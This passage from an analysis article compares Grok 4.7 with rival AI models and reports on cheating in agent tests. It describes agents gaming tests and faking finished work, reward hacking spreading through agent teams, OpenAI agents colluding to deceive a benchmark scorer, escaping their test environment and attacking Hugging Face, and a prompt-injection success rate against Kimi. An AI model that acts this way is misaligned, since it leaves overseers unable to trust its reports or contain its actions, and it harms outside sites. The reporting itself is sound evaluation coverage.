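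Rates also depend on the definition of cheating. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts only actions that go outside the scope of a test or that its rules explicitly prohibit. Under that definition, whether deleting another team's file counts depends on how the testers wrote the rules. AISI used an AI monitor to find cases and treated the results as minimums, because the monitor can miss some.

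Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the test items secret so that developers can't train on them, which also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios are fair. The press reports don't independently confirm the results, because Faisal and *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, both relied on Gray Swan's results.

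The news site TechCrunch asked SpaceXAI and five other companies for comment. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's article, includes no reply from any of them.

### Why cheating matters on long jobs

SpaceXAI had promoted Grok 4.7 as a model that works longer and checks its own work more carefully. Someone who gives it a job lasting several hours mostly sees the result, and if the model cheats successfully, the job looks finished. Gray Swan's finding therefore weakens the case for leaving Grok unsupervised, even where its benchmark scores are good.

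Automatic retries, the cheapest way to use a model that often fails, also work only if the agent does not game the tests. At the top effort settings in September, Grok cost about $4.40 less per task than Fable 5.1. If a buyer had a person check Grok's work but trusted Fable's, that saving would pay for less than three minutes of review at $100 an hour.

Grok Build can run up to eight agents at once, and agents working in teams can pick up cheating from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A model that often cheats alone is more likely to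 be the first in a team to cheat. But Vaid's agents rarely cheated alone, so a low score like Astra's doesn't guarantee that a model won't cheat in a team.

Faisal recounted that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to stay isolated during a cybersecurity benchmark, exchanged more than 70,000 messages about ways to deceive its scorer. Agents in the benchmark also escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI's top places in December therefore apply only to its newest models.

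The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, contains a quotation that extends the concern beyond the tests. Anthropic's research gives this wider concern some support. In August the company found that models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

Gray Swan's result does not contradict the safety figures that SpaceXAI published at launch, because those measured how the model handles dangerous requests. An agent can refuse to help with a cyberattack and still fake its work on an accounting job. Launch reports that stressed safety, such as Deutscher's, were also describing the model's response to dangerous requests.

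The longer training may have contributed to the cheating, because reinforcement learning can reward a shortcut that the developer didn't notice. Running Gray Swan's test on Grok 4.6 as well would show whether the rate of cheating had risen.

### Newer rivals and a delayed successor

Decrypt's complaint that Grok 4.7 was late became stronger almost at once. On 22 September GitHub added Claude Opus 5.5 to Copilot and reported that, in early testing, it resolved tasks about as well as Opus 5 with significantly fewer steps and tokens. Grok 4.7 had only just caught up with Opus 5, and it used more tokens than its own predecessor.

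OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra followed on 26 October, and by mid-November GitHub had added Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models were out by 17 November.

SpaceXAI had released its previous two models 35 and 40 days after their predecessors. But on 29 November, 69 days after Grok 4.7's release, *xAI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy Big Hat Group, described Grok 4.8 as reportedly still in beta testing, with no public price, benchmark result or release date.

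Musk had explained part of the delay on 10 November. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026), the company had used C and C++ to rewrite its software for reinforcement learning and for running models. It had also extensively revised its training data.

The same day, International Business Times UK reported, Musk said that Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. He was judging a model still in training, so the finished version could be better. Even so, his concession supports the reviewers who had placed SpaceXAI behind Anthropic, because he expected the company's next model to trail one that Anthropic had released a day after Grok 4.7.

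He also predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, by about 10 February 2027. That forecast deserves less weight than the concession, because he had to withdraw his August forecast for Grok 4.7. Even if Grok 5 does pass Opus 5.5, it might not lead the field, since Anthropic had already released Fable 5.2. Munster's August forecast that Grok would top the Artificial Analysis ranking by January now looks unlikely to come true, but it still could if Grok 5 arrives early and is a very large improvement.

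### Cheaper models from China and OpenAI

Pillai had argued that Grok could appeal to buyers who wanted low prices but distrusted Chinese developers. Since 1 July, however, GitHub Copilot customers had been able to use a lower-cost Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code, without sending their code to Moonshot. Kimi is an open-weight model, which means that other companies can download and run it, and GitHub hosts it on Microsoft's cloud.

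Gray Swan's results give buyers who worry about how Chinese models behave little reason to prefer Grok. The open-weight models it tested, including some from Moonshot and Z.ai, all cheated less often than Grok 4.7, but they had other weaknesses. When Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro faced 15 attacks that hid malicious instructions in the material it was reading, there was a 64.7% chance that at least one would succeed.

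In October, a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also beat Grok 4.7 on long command-line jobs, scoring 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 against Grok's 38.0%. One benchmark cannot establish that Kimi was better overall or cheaper per task, but it was no longer safe to assume that Grok was the stronger choice for the work its makers had emphasised.

OpenAI's Terra was a more direct challenge to Musk's case for Grok as an everyday model. GitHub described Terra as a model for everyday agentic coding and terminal work that cost less than GPT-6.1 Sol. Sol was already far cheaper per task than Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI had not lowered its token prices in response. Voss still listed Grok 4.7 at its launch prices at the end of November, although Big Hat Group reported that SpaceXAI had cut its charges for agent tools by up to 50%.
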